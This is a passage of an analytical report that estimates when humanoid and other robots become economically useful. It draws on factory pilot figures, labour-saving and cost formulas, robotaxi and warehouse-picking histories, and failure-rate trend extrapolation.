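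| Robot and task | Amount of work | Success | Speed | Human help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 loads sheet metal for welding | 90,000+ parts in about 1,250 hours | Target: over 99% per shift | Requirement: 84 seconds a cycle | Target: none per shift | Figure, BMW Group |
| Xiaomi's humanoid loads nuts | Three-hour run in March 2026 | 90.2% in March, 98% in July; people about 99% | Within the line's 76-second cycle in March | No figure | TechNode, Innovation Post |
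| Xiaomi's humanoids sort console panels | 8 hours 5 minutes in November 2026 | 90% in July; no figure for November | Enough for the station's daily needs, according to Xiaomi | No figure | Innovation Post |
| Leju's humanoids load parts at ZhaoFeng | 60,000+ parts in about 1,000 hours | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds a cycle; a skilled worker takes about 15 | No figure | City News Service |
| DYNA's robot folds towels | 200,000+ towels in three months, for 10 clients | 99% passed the quality check | About 60% of human speed, measured on napkins | None in a 24-hour napkin run | Rivière and Denain |

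Figure and BMW agree on the totals, although Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months and BMW says ten. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts means about 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours, or one every 150 seconds. That is about 56% of the output that continuous 84-second cycles would have produced. The robot may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, so the lower output doesn't prove that it was too slow.

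Figure does not report whether the robot met its targets for accuracy and interventions, and Assembly Magazine also lists them only as goals. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that just met the 99% target would still make a loading error in about four of them. The forearm was the most common hardware failure, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. According to Market Business News, BMW's account of the pilot also mentions extra safety barriers and better 5G coverage, which are not included in the price of a robot.

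The best evidence that the pilot was useful is that BMW wanted another. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that Figure 03 would begin sorting parts at Spartanburg into the order the assembly line needs. But the new trial is of a different job, and Figure has retired the model that loaded the welding fixture.

The ZhaoFeng robots loaded about 60,000 parts in 1,000 hours of running time, or 60 per hour, although a 35–40 second cycle would allow 90 to 103. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each ran an average of about 67 hours in a year, or just over eight shifts. A skilled worker could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, about six weeks' work. The robots have done production work, but these figures are weak evidence that they could work every day for a year.

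The robots could not hold the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. City News Service reports that success rates above 95% are feasible in a laboratory, but that oil stains, moving people and changing light make it necessary to keep collecting data on the line. It also reports that the robots' mean time between failures meets the required standard, but gives neither the time nor the standard.

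Xiaomi's robot fails at nut loading about twice as often as people do, with a success rate of 98% compared with their 99%. Chip.pl (2026) calculates that an eight-hour shift of 76-second cycles has about 379 attempts, so the robot would fail nearly eight times and a person fewer than four. Chip.pl also points out that we don't know how Xiaomi counted attempts, how often people intervened or how long each repair took.

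Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the November test as the company's first eight-hour shift. Two humanoids sorted flexible panels into racks in the order cars would arrive. The video shows them recharging after about three and six hours of accumulated work, but Xiaomi did not say how long the breaks lasted. When one humanoid dropped a panel, a wheeled robot retrieved it. The test is good evidence that the robots can keep working for a shift, but it doesn't establish how many panels they sorted correctly or whether the success rate on this job had improved since July.

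The highest claimed success rate is from AgiBot, another Chinese company. According to Chip.pl, its robots performed 64,828 operations during more than 64 hours of work, which the company streamed over several days, and 99.99% of the operations succeeded. That would mean about six failures. This rate is not comparable with Xiaomi's, because several robots shared the work and each tablet computer they helped to make required several operations.

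DYNA's towel count is the largest in the table. If 99% passed the quality check, about 2,000 towels failed. DYNA averaged about 2,200 towels a day, whereas one of its robots folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, so the company must have used several robots or folded towels much faster than napkins. The acceptance rate measures the quality of the finished towels and doesn't show whether people helped with some of them.

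Other companies openly include human help in their service. After Physical Intelligence included Weave's laundry data in pretraining, Weave's remote specialists intervened half as often per load, and instances of two or more missed grasps in a row fell by 42%. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but Rivière and Denain note that people had to operate the robots remotely in many unusual situations.

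Ultra, which also uses Physical Intelligence's models, packs online orders in customers' warehouses. Its robot worked a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If this is a share of time, as it is in Weave's figures, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One helper could then serve 27 robots if they never needed help at the same time, but they often would. If the robots fail independently, two or more would need help at once about 5% of the time with ten robots and about 16% of the time with 20.

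Rivière and Denain do not report how often Amazon's Vulcan calls a person for help. Without that figure, its near-human speed per item is not enough to work out how much labour the robot saves.

### How much labour does an imperfect robot save?

Suppose a person needs t seconds for one unit of work. A robot attempts each unit once, a share f of the attempts fail, and each failure takes r seconds of somebody's time, including the time to finish the unit. On average, each unit then takes f × r seconds of human time instead of t:

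share of labour saved = 1 − f·r/t

At ZhaoFeng, t is 15 seconds. If fixing each failure takes two minutes (r = 120 seconds), a robot that fails 2% of the time needs 2.4 seconds of help per part and saves 84% of the labour. One that fails 10% of the time needs 12 seconds and saves only 20%. At a failure rate of 12.5% (t/r), the robot saves no labour.

The table gives the labour saved on a 15-second task for different recovery times.

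| Failure rate | 15 seconds to recover | 2 minutes to recover | 10 minutes to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 60% |
| 2% | 98% | 84% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | −300% |

A 10% failure rate is tolerable if someone can do each failed unit by hand in 15 seconds. But if a technician has to spend ten minutes restarting the robot after each failure, the restarts take four times as much labour as the robot replaces. Halving the recovery time saves as much labour as halving the failure rate, and it may be easier.

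No single success rate therefore makes a robot ready for work. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says that an electronics manufacturer set a goal of only 90% success for a cable-handling task. It says that five start-ups missed the manufacturer's targets and that its own robot met them, with a 98% success rate. These claims come from a press release, but they suggest that some customers will accept a robot that fails one time in ten. Embodied AI keeps an operator on hand for situations its newest robot has not encountered before.

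The formula assumes that the helper can do something else between failures. If a person has to watch one robot constantly, the robot saves no labour even if it never fails. Failure monitors like those Agia developed can help, because a reliable alarm lets the helper stop watching and an early one reduces r.

On an assembly line, r also has to include the time lost by everyone who is waiting. If each failure at Xiaomi's nut station stopped 20 people for two minutes, it would waste 40 person-minutes. Over a shift of 379 cycles, a robot with a 98% success rate would fail about four more times than a person with a 99% rate. Those extra failures would waste about two and a half hours of labour, while the robot would save eight. At its March success rate of 90.2%, the robot would have failed about 33 more times than a person and wasted 22 hours. If a failed nut could instead go to a repair bench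 without stopping the line, the March robot might already have been useful.

### How much can the robot cost?

Even a robot that saves labour may cost more than the labour is worth. If the robot costs c per hour of operation, takes T seconds per unit and replaces a worker who costs w per hour, it is cheaper when

c·T + w·f·r < w·t

which is the same as

c/w < (t − f·r)/T

For a robot like ZhaoFeng's, with a cycle of 37.5 seconds, 2% failures and two minutes per failure, the right-hand side is 12.6/37.5, or about 0.34. An hour of the robot must therefore cost less than about a third as much as an hour of the worker's time.

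Eliminating failures would raise this limit only to 0.40, but cutting the cycle to 15 seconds would raise it to 0.84. If failures really take about two minutes to fix, ZhaoFeng is right to make a 15-second cycle its next goal. At a 10% failure rate, the limit would be only 0.08, and reliability would be more urgent than speed.

The hourly cost of a robot depends heavily on how many hours it works. Rivière and Denain price Figure's humanoid at $130,000. If it lasts five years, and installation, maintenance and other expenses double the total cost, it would cost about $13 an hour when run for 4,000 hours a year, but about $42 an hour when run for 1,250. To break even against a worker who costs $36 an hour, a robot with ZhaoFeng's speed and failure rate could cost at most about $12 an hour. Figure's robot would almost meet that limit at 4,000 hours a year, but would be far too expensive at 1,250.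 In a country with lower wages, the robot would have to be cheaper still.

Installation can be a large part of the cost. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that businesses tend to expect humanoids to be "plug-and-play", but have to recalibrate them and reorganise the work around them. Bill Ray of Gartner, another research firm, argues that a robot able to do many jobs can justify its higher price only if it does several of them. For a single fixed job, an ordinary industrial arm is often the better purchase. City News Service gives the arm's cycle time as around 10 seconds, though the arm is harder to adapt when a small factory keeps changing what it makes.

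### Can long hours make up for low speed?

The arithmetic supports the claim that a 20-hour day makes up for the ZhaoFeng robots' low speed. At 37.5 seconds per part, a robot would load 1,920 parts in 20 hours, as many as a worker loads in eight hours at 15 seconds per part. DYNA's robot, at 60% of human speed, could do more than 14 hours of human work in 24 hours.

This comparison assumes that the station would otherwise stand idle for 16 hours. A factory that already runs three shifts would need three of the ZhaoFeng robots to replace the three workers at one station, so the robots' long hours would bring no advantage over a robot that replaced one worker on one shift.

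For a robot to catch up after hours, the work also has to be able to wait. A laundry can leave a heap of towels for the robot to fold overnight, but on a car line, a robot that misses the 76-second cycle holds up the next car. ZhaoFeng is exploring whether robots could instead use the hours when the line is stopped to calibrate positions, which would add two or three hours of production time a day.

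Night work also makes recovery slower, because there may be nobody around to help. If a robot averages ten hours between failures it can't fix itself and is left alone for a 12-hour night, it would work for only about seven hours on average, since any failure would stop it until morning. A remote helper could restart it after many software errors, but could do little about a broken forearm. Charging also interrupts the work, unless batteries can be swapped or robots can take turns.

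Long hours are therefore most valuable where work can pile up safely and failures are rare or easy to fix remotely. But they spread the robot's purchase price over more units everywhere.

### When failures cost more than time

A robot's failure can damage goods as well as waste somebody's time. At $36 an hour, loading a 15-second part by hand costs 15 cents. If each robot failure damages goods worth $20, a 2% failure rate costs 40 cents per part in damage alone. The robot would have to fail less than 0.75% of the time to save any money, even if it were free.

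Unnoticed failures can be more expensive still. If a robot drops a panel, someone can pick it up, but if it puts the panel in the wrong slot, a worker on the line might fit it to the wrong car, which would take much longer to correct. A company should therefore count wrong results separately from stops.

The standard for avoiding injuries must be much stricter. A robot that performs 379 cycles a shift, 250 days a year, completes about 95,000 cycles a year. If it did something dangerous once in a million cycles, that would happen about once every ten years, but in a fleet of 1,000 such robots it would happen about 95 times a year. As with self-driving cars, ordinary success rates are almost no help in estimating how often such rare events occur. Demonstrating a rate this low by testing alone would take about three million cycles without an incident.

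Francesco Stella, the chief executive of Embodied AI, says people can review a chatbot's answer before they act on it, but a robot's mistake has immediate physical consequences. To make mistakes less harmful, his company built its AIR robot with motors in the torso and light arms that give way on contact. Amazon instead keeps people out of the area where its Vulcan robot works. Both approaches can make a given failure rate more acceptable, but separating robots from people works only where a company controls the space, which rules out most homes.

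### Why a slow home robot may still be useful

A home robot can be useful at a success rate that would be too low for a factory. Suppose it folds 80% of the laundry and leaves the rest in the basket. Folding the rest takes the owner no longer than it would have without the robot, so the robot saves 80% of the work. In the formula, r equals t. At ZhaoFeng, with two minutes per failure, a robot with the same success rate would increase the total labour by 60%.

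Speed also matters less in a home, because the owner can do something else while the robot works. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. They also think that the range of chores a home robot can do and its ability to cope with changes matter more than its speed or success on any one task.

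A subscription to 1X's Neo costs $499 a month. An owner who values an hour of free time at $20 would need to save about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, to justify the subscription. Folding laundry would rarely save that much, so the range of chores the robot can do matters. Any time the owner spends supervising the robot, correcting its mistakes or replacing broken plates reduces the savings.

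1X's Neo robot cannot yet do most chores alone. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X will block cooking at first, and its remote experts are employees in the United States who control the robot through a virtual-reality headset. In an early press trial, with a person controlling it throughout, Neo took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

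Having an employee control the robot remotely saves the owner time but may increase the total amount of human work. If the employee spends two minutes folding a shirt that the owner could fold in 30 seconds, the chore takes four times as much labour. At $36 an hour, the whole $499 subscription would pay for about 14 hours of an employee's time, with nothing left for the robot. 1X also gets training data from these sessions, which may justify some of the expense for a while, but in the long run the subscription makes sense only if Neo learns to do most of the work itself.

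1X had planned to start deliveries in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere from 2027. In November 2026 SMARTmania reported that the company's Californian factory was making robots, but it still described the first owners' experience in the future tense. Neo's orders are evidence that people want a home robot, but they do not yet show how reliably Neo works in homes.

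## How long have robots taken to go from demonstration to service?

Robots drove through traffic, picked items off warehouse shelves and folded towels years before any customer could pay for these services. Those delays are a rough guide to how soon today's demonstrations might lead to regular service.

In the table below, a demonstration is convincing if a robot did a recognisable version of the job without a person controlling it. Paid service excludes taxis with an employee at the wheel. Wide service means regular work for many customers or at many sites, and what qualifies is partly a matter of judgement.

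| Task | First convincing demonstration | First paid service | Wide service | Lag to paid service | Lag to wide service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 2005 in a desert, 2007 in traffic | 2020, in a suburb of Phoenix | 2026, in 15 US cities | 13–15 years | 19–21 years |
| Picking warehouse items | 2015, 10 of 12 items | By early 2020 | By early 2026 | 5 years at most | 11 years at most |
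| Folding towels | 2010, 50 of 50 towels | 2025, in commercial laundries | Not yet | 15 years | More than 16 years |

### What the early self-driving cars proved

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The vehicle that went farthest covered about 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and the winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours. DARPA supplied the route as a list of coordinates, and there was no ordinary traffic. The 2005 race showed that software could use lasers and cameras to follow a rough road and avoid obstacles.

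DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge was closer to taxi driving. The cars drove about 60 miles around a disused air base, where they had to merge, park and give way at junctions to each other and to human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists finished. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

Finishing was impressive but gave almost no evidence of safety. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. A car that had such crashes a thousand times as often would still have about a 99% chance of driving 60 miles without one.

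### Why rare events took so long

Google hired several leading engineers from the DARPA challenges and in 2009 started a self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016. By the rule of three, a company needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have such crashes less often than human drivers do. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take nearly four years to cover that distance. Miles driven before any substantial change to the software would count for less.

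Finding the problems also takes a long time. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, such as a flooded street or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. The car will meet a strange event roughly every 1,000 miles. Engineers who fix the first ten kinds still have 990 left, and they may wait a long time to see a second example of any particular kind.

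Tesla's self-driving software improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take nearly 17 years.

### Small areas and remote help

Waymo started service before its cars could drive everywhere. It began charging passengers around Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee in the driver's seat, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. The first service area had good weather and mostly wide suburban streets, which Waymo could map in detail. Its cars met fewer kinds of unusual events there than they would have somewhere like central Boston in winter.

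The service stayed small for years. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver more than two years after the public opening. Its newer services still start in limited areas. Its Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles in October 2026, according to Waymo (2026).

Waymo's cars can also stop and signal remote staff for help. The staff advise the car, but its own software still does the driving. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to count 161,824 of these stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four per 100 rides, or one about every 200 miles.

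This help takes little labour. The stops averaged about 73 an hour across the state. If each took five minutes, an average of about six people would have been busy at any time, for a service that provided more than 300,000 rides a week. Waymo would need more staff to cover busy periods, and other people to clean, charge and recover the cars. Still, remote help let Waymo offer a useful service long before its cars could handle every situation alone.

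The method works only if the car can detect that it needs help and stop safely. A warehouse robot that can't grip an item can usually wait for a person, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil may not be able to.

### Promises that failed

Many companies underestimated these difficulties when they set dates. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo let some members of the public try its cars in 2017, but with employees at the wheel. It opened driverless rides to everyone in 2020, eight years after Brin's remark.

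Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. Instead, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they had funded, in 2022. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither happened on time.

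These people had seen working prototypes and had better information than most outsiders. They also had money to raise or cars to sell, so their dates are poor evidence of what a disinterested expert would have predicted. But a forecaster today often has to rely on dates from robot companies with the same incentives.

Extrapolating from real growth can fail too. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo had grown from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and calculated that at that rate it would probably reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026, Waymo reported just over 400,000 rides a week (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

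Pessimists could have made a larger error by concluding in early 2023 that robotaxis would not succeed, because Waymo had driven only a million miles without a driver after 14 years of work. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that in 2026 the company was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. That is about 50 times as many as in May 2023.

### Waymo's record in late 2026

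Waymo operates in 15 US cities and has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The 95% reduction implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, chance alone can't explain the difference. If we treat the estimate for human drivers as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

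Waymo made this comparison itself, but other researchers can check it because Waymo used public crash reports and published its method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, but that result probably rests on relatively few miles, because Waymo did not open to the public there until 2025.

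Waymo's comparison applies only to surface streets, and its freeway service has gone much worse. The company began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused the service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed it in July. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of them had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets.

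CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets. All the cars run similar software, so one car's mistake is likely to recur across the fleet. The cars therefore handle particular situations badly despite their excellent average record. Remote staff can't help in these situations if the car drives on without contacting them.

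Robotaxis are still not clearly profitable, even in wide service. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss could be smaller or larger. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

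### Why warehouse picking was quicker

*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules of the contest, which Amazon held in Seattle in 2015. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 listed products from a shelf and put them in a container, with no human control. The teams knew in advance which 25 products might be on the shelf, and they received a file listing what was in each bin.

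The winning robot, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. It was far ahead of the rest. The 26 teams together picked only 36 correct items, and about half the teams scored zero.

Small variations caused trouble even with 25 known products. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made a big difference to how well the robots could recognise it. The organisers let each team choose which version to use, but Correll and colleagues point out that a real warehouse robot would have to handle both.

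The next year's contest had more cluttered bins. The winner picked nine of 12 items, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The other leading teams put their container under the shelf, with a board as a ramp, so that dropped items would slide into it. Average scores among the top ten teams rose by 38%, but the winning total fell from ten items to nine, so a forecaster comparing only the winning totals would have seen no progress.

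By early 2020, a robot running software from the start-up Covariant was picking orders in the warehouse of Obeta, a German electrical wholesaler. Other robots may have started earlier, so the lag from demonstration to paid service was at most five years. Amazon's Vulcan robot now works at close to human speed.

Picking had several advantages over driving. A failed pick usually wastes a few seconds, and a person can take over the difficult items while the robot does the rest. Suction also avoids much of the difficulty of building a hand. Among the 25 teams that Correll and colleagues surveyed, eight of the nine that used suction scored points in 2015, compared with five of the other 16. The suction teams may have been better in other ways, but the winner held items with suction alone.

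### Why towel folding was not

In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels. It picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras to find the corners, and folded it on a table. Ness (2010) reported for the university that the program found corners by shape rather than by colour or pattern, so the robot could fold unfamiliar towels of different sizes.

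The robot folded all 50 towels in its test. By the rule of three, its failure rate was probably below 6%, and it had already shown transfer to new objects. But it was extremely slow, averaging 1,478 seconds (about 25 minutes) per towel, according to the team's paper as quoted in a reader's comment under Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010).

At that speed, the robot could fold about 58 towels in 24 hours. It would have needed more than nine years to fold the 200,000 towels that DYNA's robots folded in three months.

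A laundry would have rejected the Berkeley robot on speed and price alone. DYNA used a robot foundation model, which did not exist in 2010, rather than a faster version of the Berkeley program. Most of the 15-year lag was therefore a wait for a different method, and nobody could have predicted from the 50 successful folds how long that wait would be.

### What three lags can support

The table leaves out tasks that have not reached service, which makes the lags look shorter than they are. Suppose researchers demonstrated ten tasks in 2010 that would take 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40 years to reach service. The average lag would be 22 years. By 2026 only the first four would have reached service, with an average lag of ten years.

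Lags measured only on tasks that reached service leave out tasks like cooking. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had two robots make pancakes around 2010, but Rivière and Denain still rate simple home cooking at their lowest stage. The lags also leave out companies that quit. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business in 2024, so the 13-year lag for cars is that of the leading company, not a typical developer.

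The lag also depends on which demonstration is counted as the first. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. Counting from that drive, robotaxis took 25 years to enter service. DYNA's 24-hour napkin-folding run came in the same year as its commercial towel folding. A robot that is already fast and reliable enough for a customer when it is demonstrated can enter service within months.

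A dropped towel does little harm, which is a good reason to expect shorter lags for most handling tasks than for cars. A developer can test in days, rather than years, whether a robot folds with 99% reliability. But towel folding took at least as long as robotaxis to reach service, so harmless failures are not enough to make the lag short. The robot also has to be fast and cheap, and somebody has to pay for developing it. Waymo raised $16 billion in one funding round in February 2026, and towel folding almost certainly had no comparable funding for most of its 15 years.

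Cars had other advantages that robots with hands lack. Their motors, brakes and steering already worked reliably, whereas Figure's robot at BMW had trouble with its forearms. Roads also have standard signs and markings, which kitchen cupboards lack. Driving is a single task with a huge market, so one development effort could pay for itself in every city, while a home robot has to learn many chores that are each worth much less.

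Robot foundation models may partly reverse this last disadvantage. If training on one chore makes the next one easier to learn, later chores could reach service much faster than towel folding did. Early results with pretraining support this, but no household chore has yet gone from a first demonstration to wide service this way.

For tasks that reach the market, a reasonable range is 5 to 15 years from the first convincing demonstration to paid service, and 10 to more than 20 years to wide service. Work in warehouses and laundries, where failures do little harm and people can take over, should usually be towards the low end, while work near children or hot stoves should take longer. Physical Intelligence's robot washed a greasy pan in December 2025. If that counts as the first convincing demonstration, paid pan-washing by robots would arrive between about 2030 and 2040, if it arrives at all.

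## How fast are robots improving, and can the trend be extrapolated?

If robots now improve much faster than before, the long waits of the past would be a poor guide. To find out, we need a measure other than the success rate, which doesn't track progress well once a robot is already good at its job.

### Failures and odds

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to rise more slowly as a robot gets close to perfect, even if engineers are making as much progress as ever. A robot that improves from 98% to 99% gains only one percentage point, but it needs help half as often. Hardly anyone would notice the same gain in a robot that improves from 50% to 51%.

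When success rates are high, the failure rate is a better measure of progress than the success rate, because it can keep halving. If it halves at regular intervals, its logarithm falls in a straight line, which is easy to extend. The failure rate works badly when success rates are low. A robot that improves from 1% to 10% success has made a breakthrough, but its failure rate has only fallen from 99% to 90%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) work at both high and low success rates.

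In Generalist's tests on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, for example, a model trained from scratch succeeded 2% of the time, GEN-0 50% and GEN-1 99%.

| Measure | From scratch to GEN-0 | GEN-0 to GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Up 48 points | Up 49 points |
| Failure rate | Halved | Cut to a fiftieth |
| Odds of success | 49 times higher | 99 times higher |

Above about 90% success, the failure rate and the odds give nearly the same trend. The failure rate is more convenient in that range, because the human help a robot needs is roughly proportional to it.

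### How far Xiaomi's trend can go

Xiaomi's humanoid failed at loading nuts 9.8% of the time in March 2026 and 2% of the time in July. The number of halvings is

log₂(9.8 / 2) ≈ 2.3

which over four months means one halving about every seven and a half weeks. At that pace, the robot would have matched the 1% failure rate of human workers by early September and would reach 0.1% around March 2027.

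These dates depend on only two measurements. The March run lasted three hours, or about 142 attempts at the line's 76-second cycle. If the July figure came from a single eight-hour shift, the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from about five weeks to nearly four months because of chance alone. The robot might then reach 0.1% as early as December 2026 or as late as the end of 2027.

Improvement may also slow because rarer faults take longer to find, as they did with self-driving cars. At a 2% failure rate, one robot working around the clock produces 100 failures to learn from in about four days, but at 0.1% it would need 88 days. Xiaomi could make up for this by running 20 robots at once, but only if they encountered the same kinds of fault.

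We can't tell from the nut-loading record how fast robots will improve at other stations. In July, Xiaomi's robots succeeded 90% of the time at both sorting console panels and handling empty transport containers, about the same rate as nut loading in March. If they had then improved as fast as they did at nut loading, they would have reached about 98% in November. Xiaomi gave no November success rate for panel sorting, so we can't check.

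Chip.pl suggests that people's advantage may shrink faster than demonstrations imply if robots keep improving this quickly while taking on new stations. It also warns that the 98% might not last through several weeks of changing batches of parts.

Other companies' figures give very different rates. On Generalist's three jobs, the average failure rate fell from 36% with GEN-0 to 1% with GEN-1 five months later, so it halved about once a month. But Generalist chose which tasks to report, and a halving time calculated from a company's best tasks will usually be shorter than the one for its typical task.

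### Time horizons and Tesla's slow doubling

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress in software work by time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Leaving aside a correction for lucky guesses, METR fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks and about 35% of two-hour tasks. If the curve held for very short tasks, the same system would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 18 seconds or less. A long time horizon therefore doesn't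 imply the reliability a factory needs.

In July 2025 METR compared horizons across several kinds of work. For software, mathematics and science questions, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. Over five years, that rate would give an eightfold improvement, while doubling every four months would give one of about 33,000 times.

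METR built the driving estimate differently from the others, starting with the average distance between disengagements (when a driver takes over from the software). The distances came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR discarded software versions with few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted miles to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour.

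If a car averages k minutes between disengagements and the risk is constant, its chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is 50% when t is about 0.69k, and METR used that value of t as the car's time horizon.

Drivers who volunteer their data may use the software mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed for a comparison. The estimate stops in mid-2025, so it leaves out later versions of Tesla's software. California's 2026 count of Waymo cars requesting remote advice can't extend the estimate, because a car that requests advice is still driving itself.

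The Tesla figure shows that an AI system that acts in the physical world can improve much more slowly than one that writes software. But the figure covers only one product, and a crash is far more serious than a dropped towel. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even the software trend depends on the choice of tasks. Of its 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only 5 and estimated the rest.

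### Why length is a poor guide to handling tasks

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR found that this holds for software but hardly at all for questions about videos, probably because a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer than one about a short video.

Long household chores have more steps that can go wrong, but a very short task can still be harder for a robot if it requires precision and contact. For example, a robot may have more trouble turning a key, which takes a person a couple of seconds, than tidying a room, which may take a person ten minutes.

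*Foresight* (2026), a study of how to detect robot failures, provides a small example. The same type of policy made 40 attempts at each of several tasks, and every attempt lasted about 1,150 steps. It succeeded in 50% of attempts at an arranging task but only 8% of attempts at a Lego task that required precision. If β were 0.6, as in software, length could explain this gap only if the Lego task took a person about 17 times as long. That is hard to believe, so the precision required probably explains most of the difference.

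*RoboClock* (Zhao and L., 2026) tests timing with 60 simulated tasks where a robot can fail by acting too early, responding too late or working too slowly. The simulated clock keeps running while the model calculates its next movement, so a slow model can't catch an object as it rolls off a table, a catch that takes a person less than a second.

Robots need to correct their movements often when they are in contact with objects. A VLA usually plans a series of movements and carries out some of them before it plans again. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) tested a method that adjusts how many movements a real arm makes before replanning. The arm made fewer movements between plans when it was grasping or placing something, so it could react sooner.

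That number is called the "execution horizon". *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) defines another measure, "average success length", as the average number of consecutive tasks a robot completes in a sequence. Neither measures how long a task takes a human, so a forecaster can't compare either with METR's software horizons.

Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for manipulation in 2026. METR had gathered data on 18 RLBench tasks, using the length of each demonstration as the human time, but it left to future work whether the longer tasks were harder.

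For repetitive work, we could use the same method as for driving. With a 76-second cycle, Xiaomi's nut-loading robot would have had a 50% horizon of about 9 minutes in March and 44 minutes in July. These horizons are the failure rate in different units, so a robot that can load nuts for 44 minutes may not be able to do other jobs that take a person 44 minutes. It would be more useful to calculate separate horizons for groups of tasks that need similar precision, after checking that longer tasks in each group are harder.

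### Epoch's fourteen tasks in late 2026

Another way to look for progress is to apply the definitions Rivière and Denain published for Epoch's February ratings to later evidence. In the table below, a task has moved if the evidence meets the definition of a higher stage. It is unmoved if relevant evidence falls short of the next stage or the task was already at the top stage. "Unclear" means the evidence doesn't show whether the task has moved, and robots may well have made progress on those tasks.

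| Task | February stage | Late 2026 | Later evidence, or what a higher stage would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Moved to pilot | Weave's robots fold customers' mixed clothing in a laundromat, with remote help |
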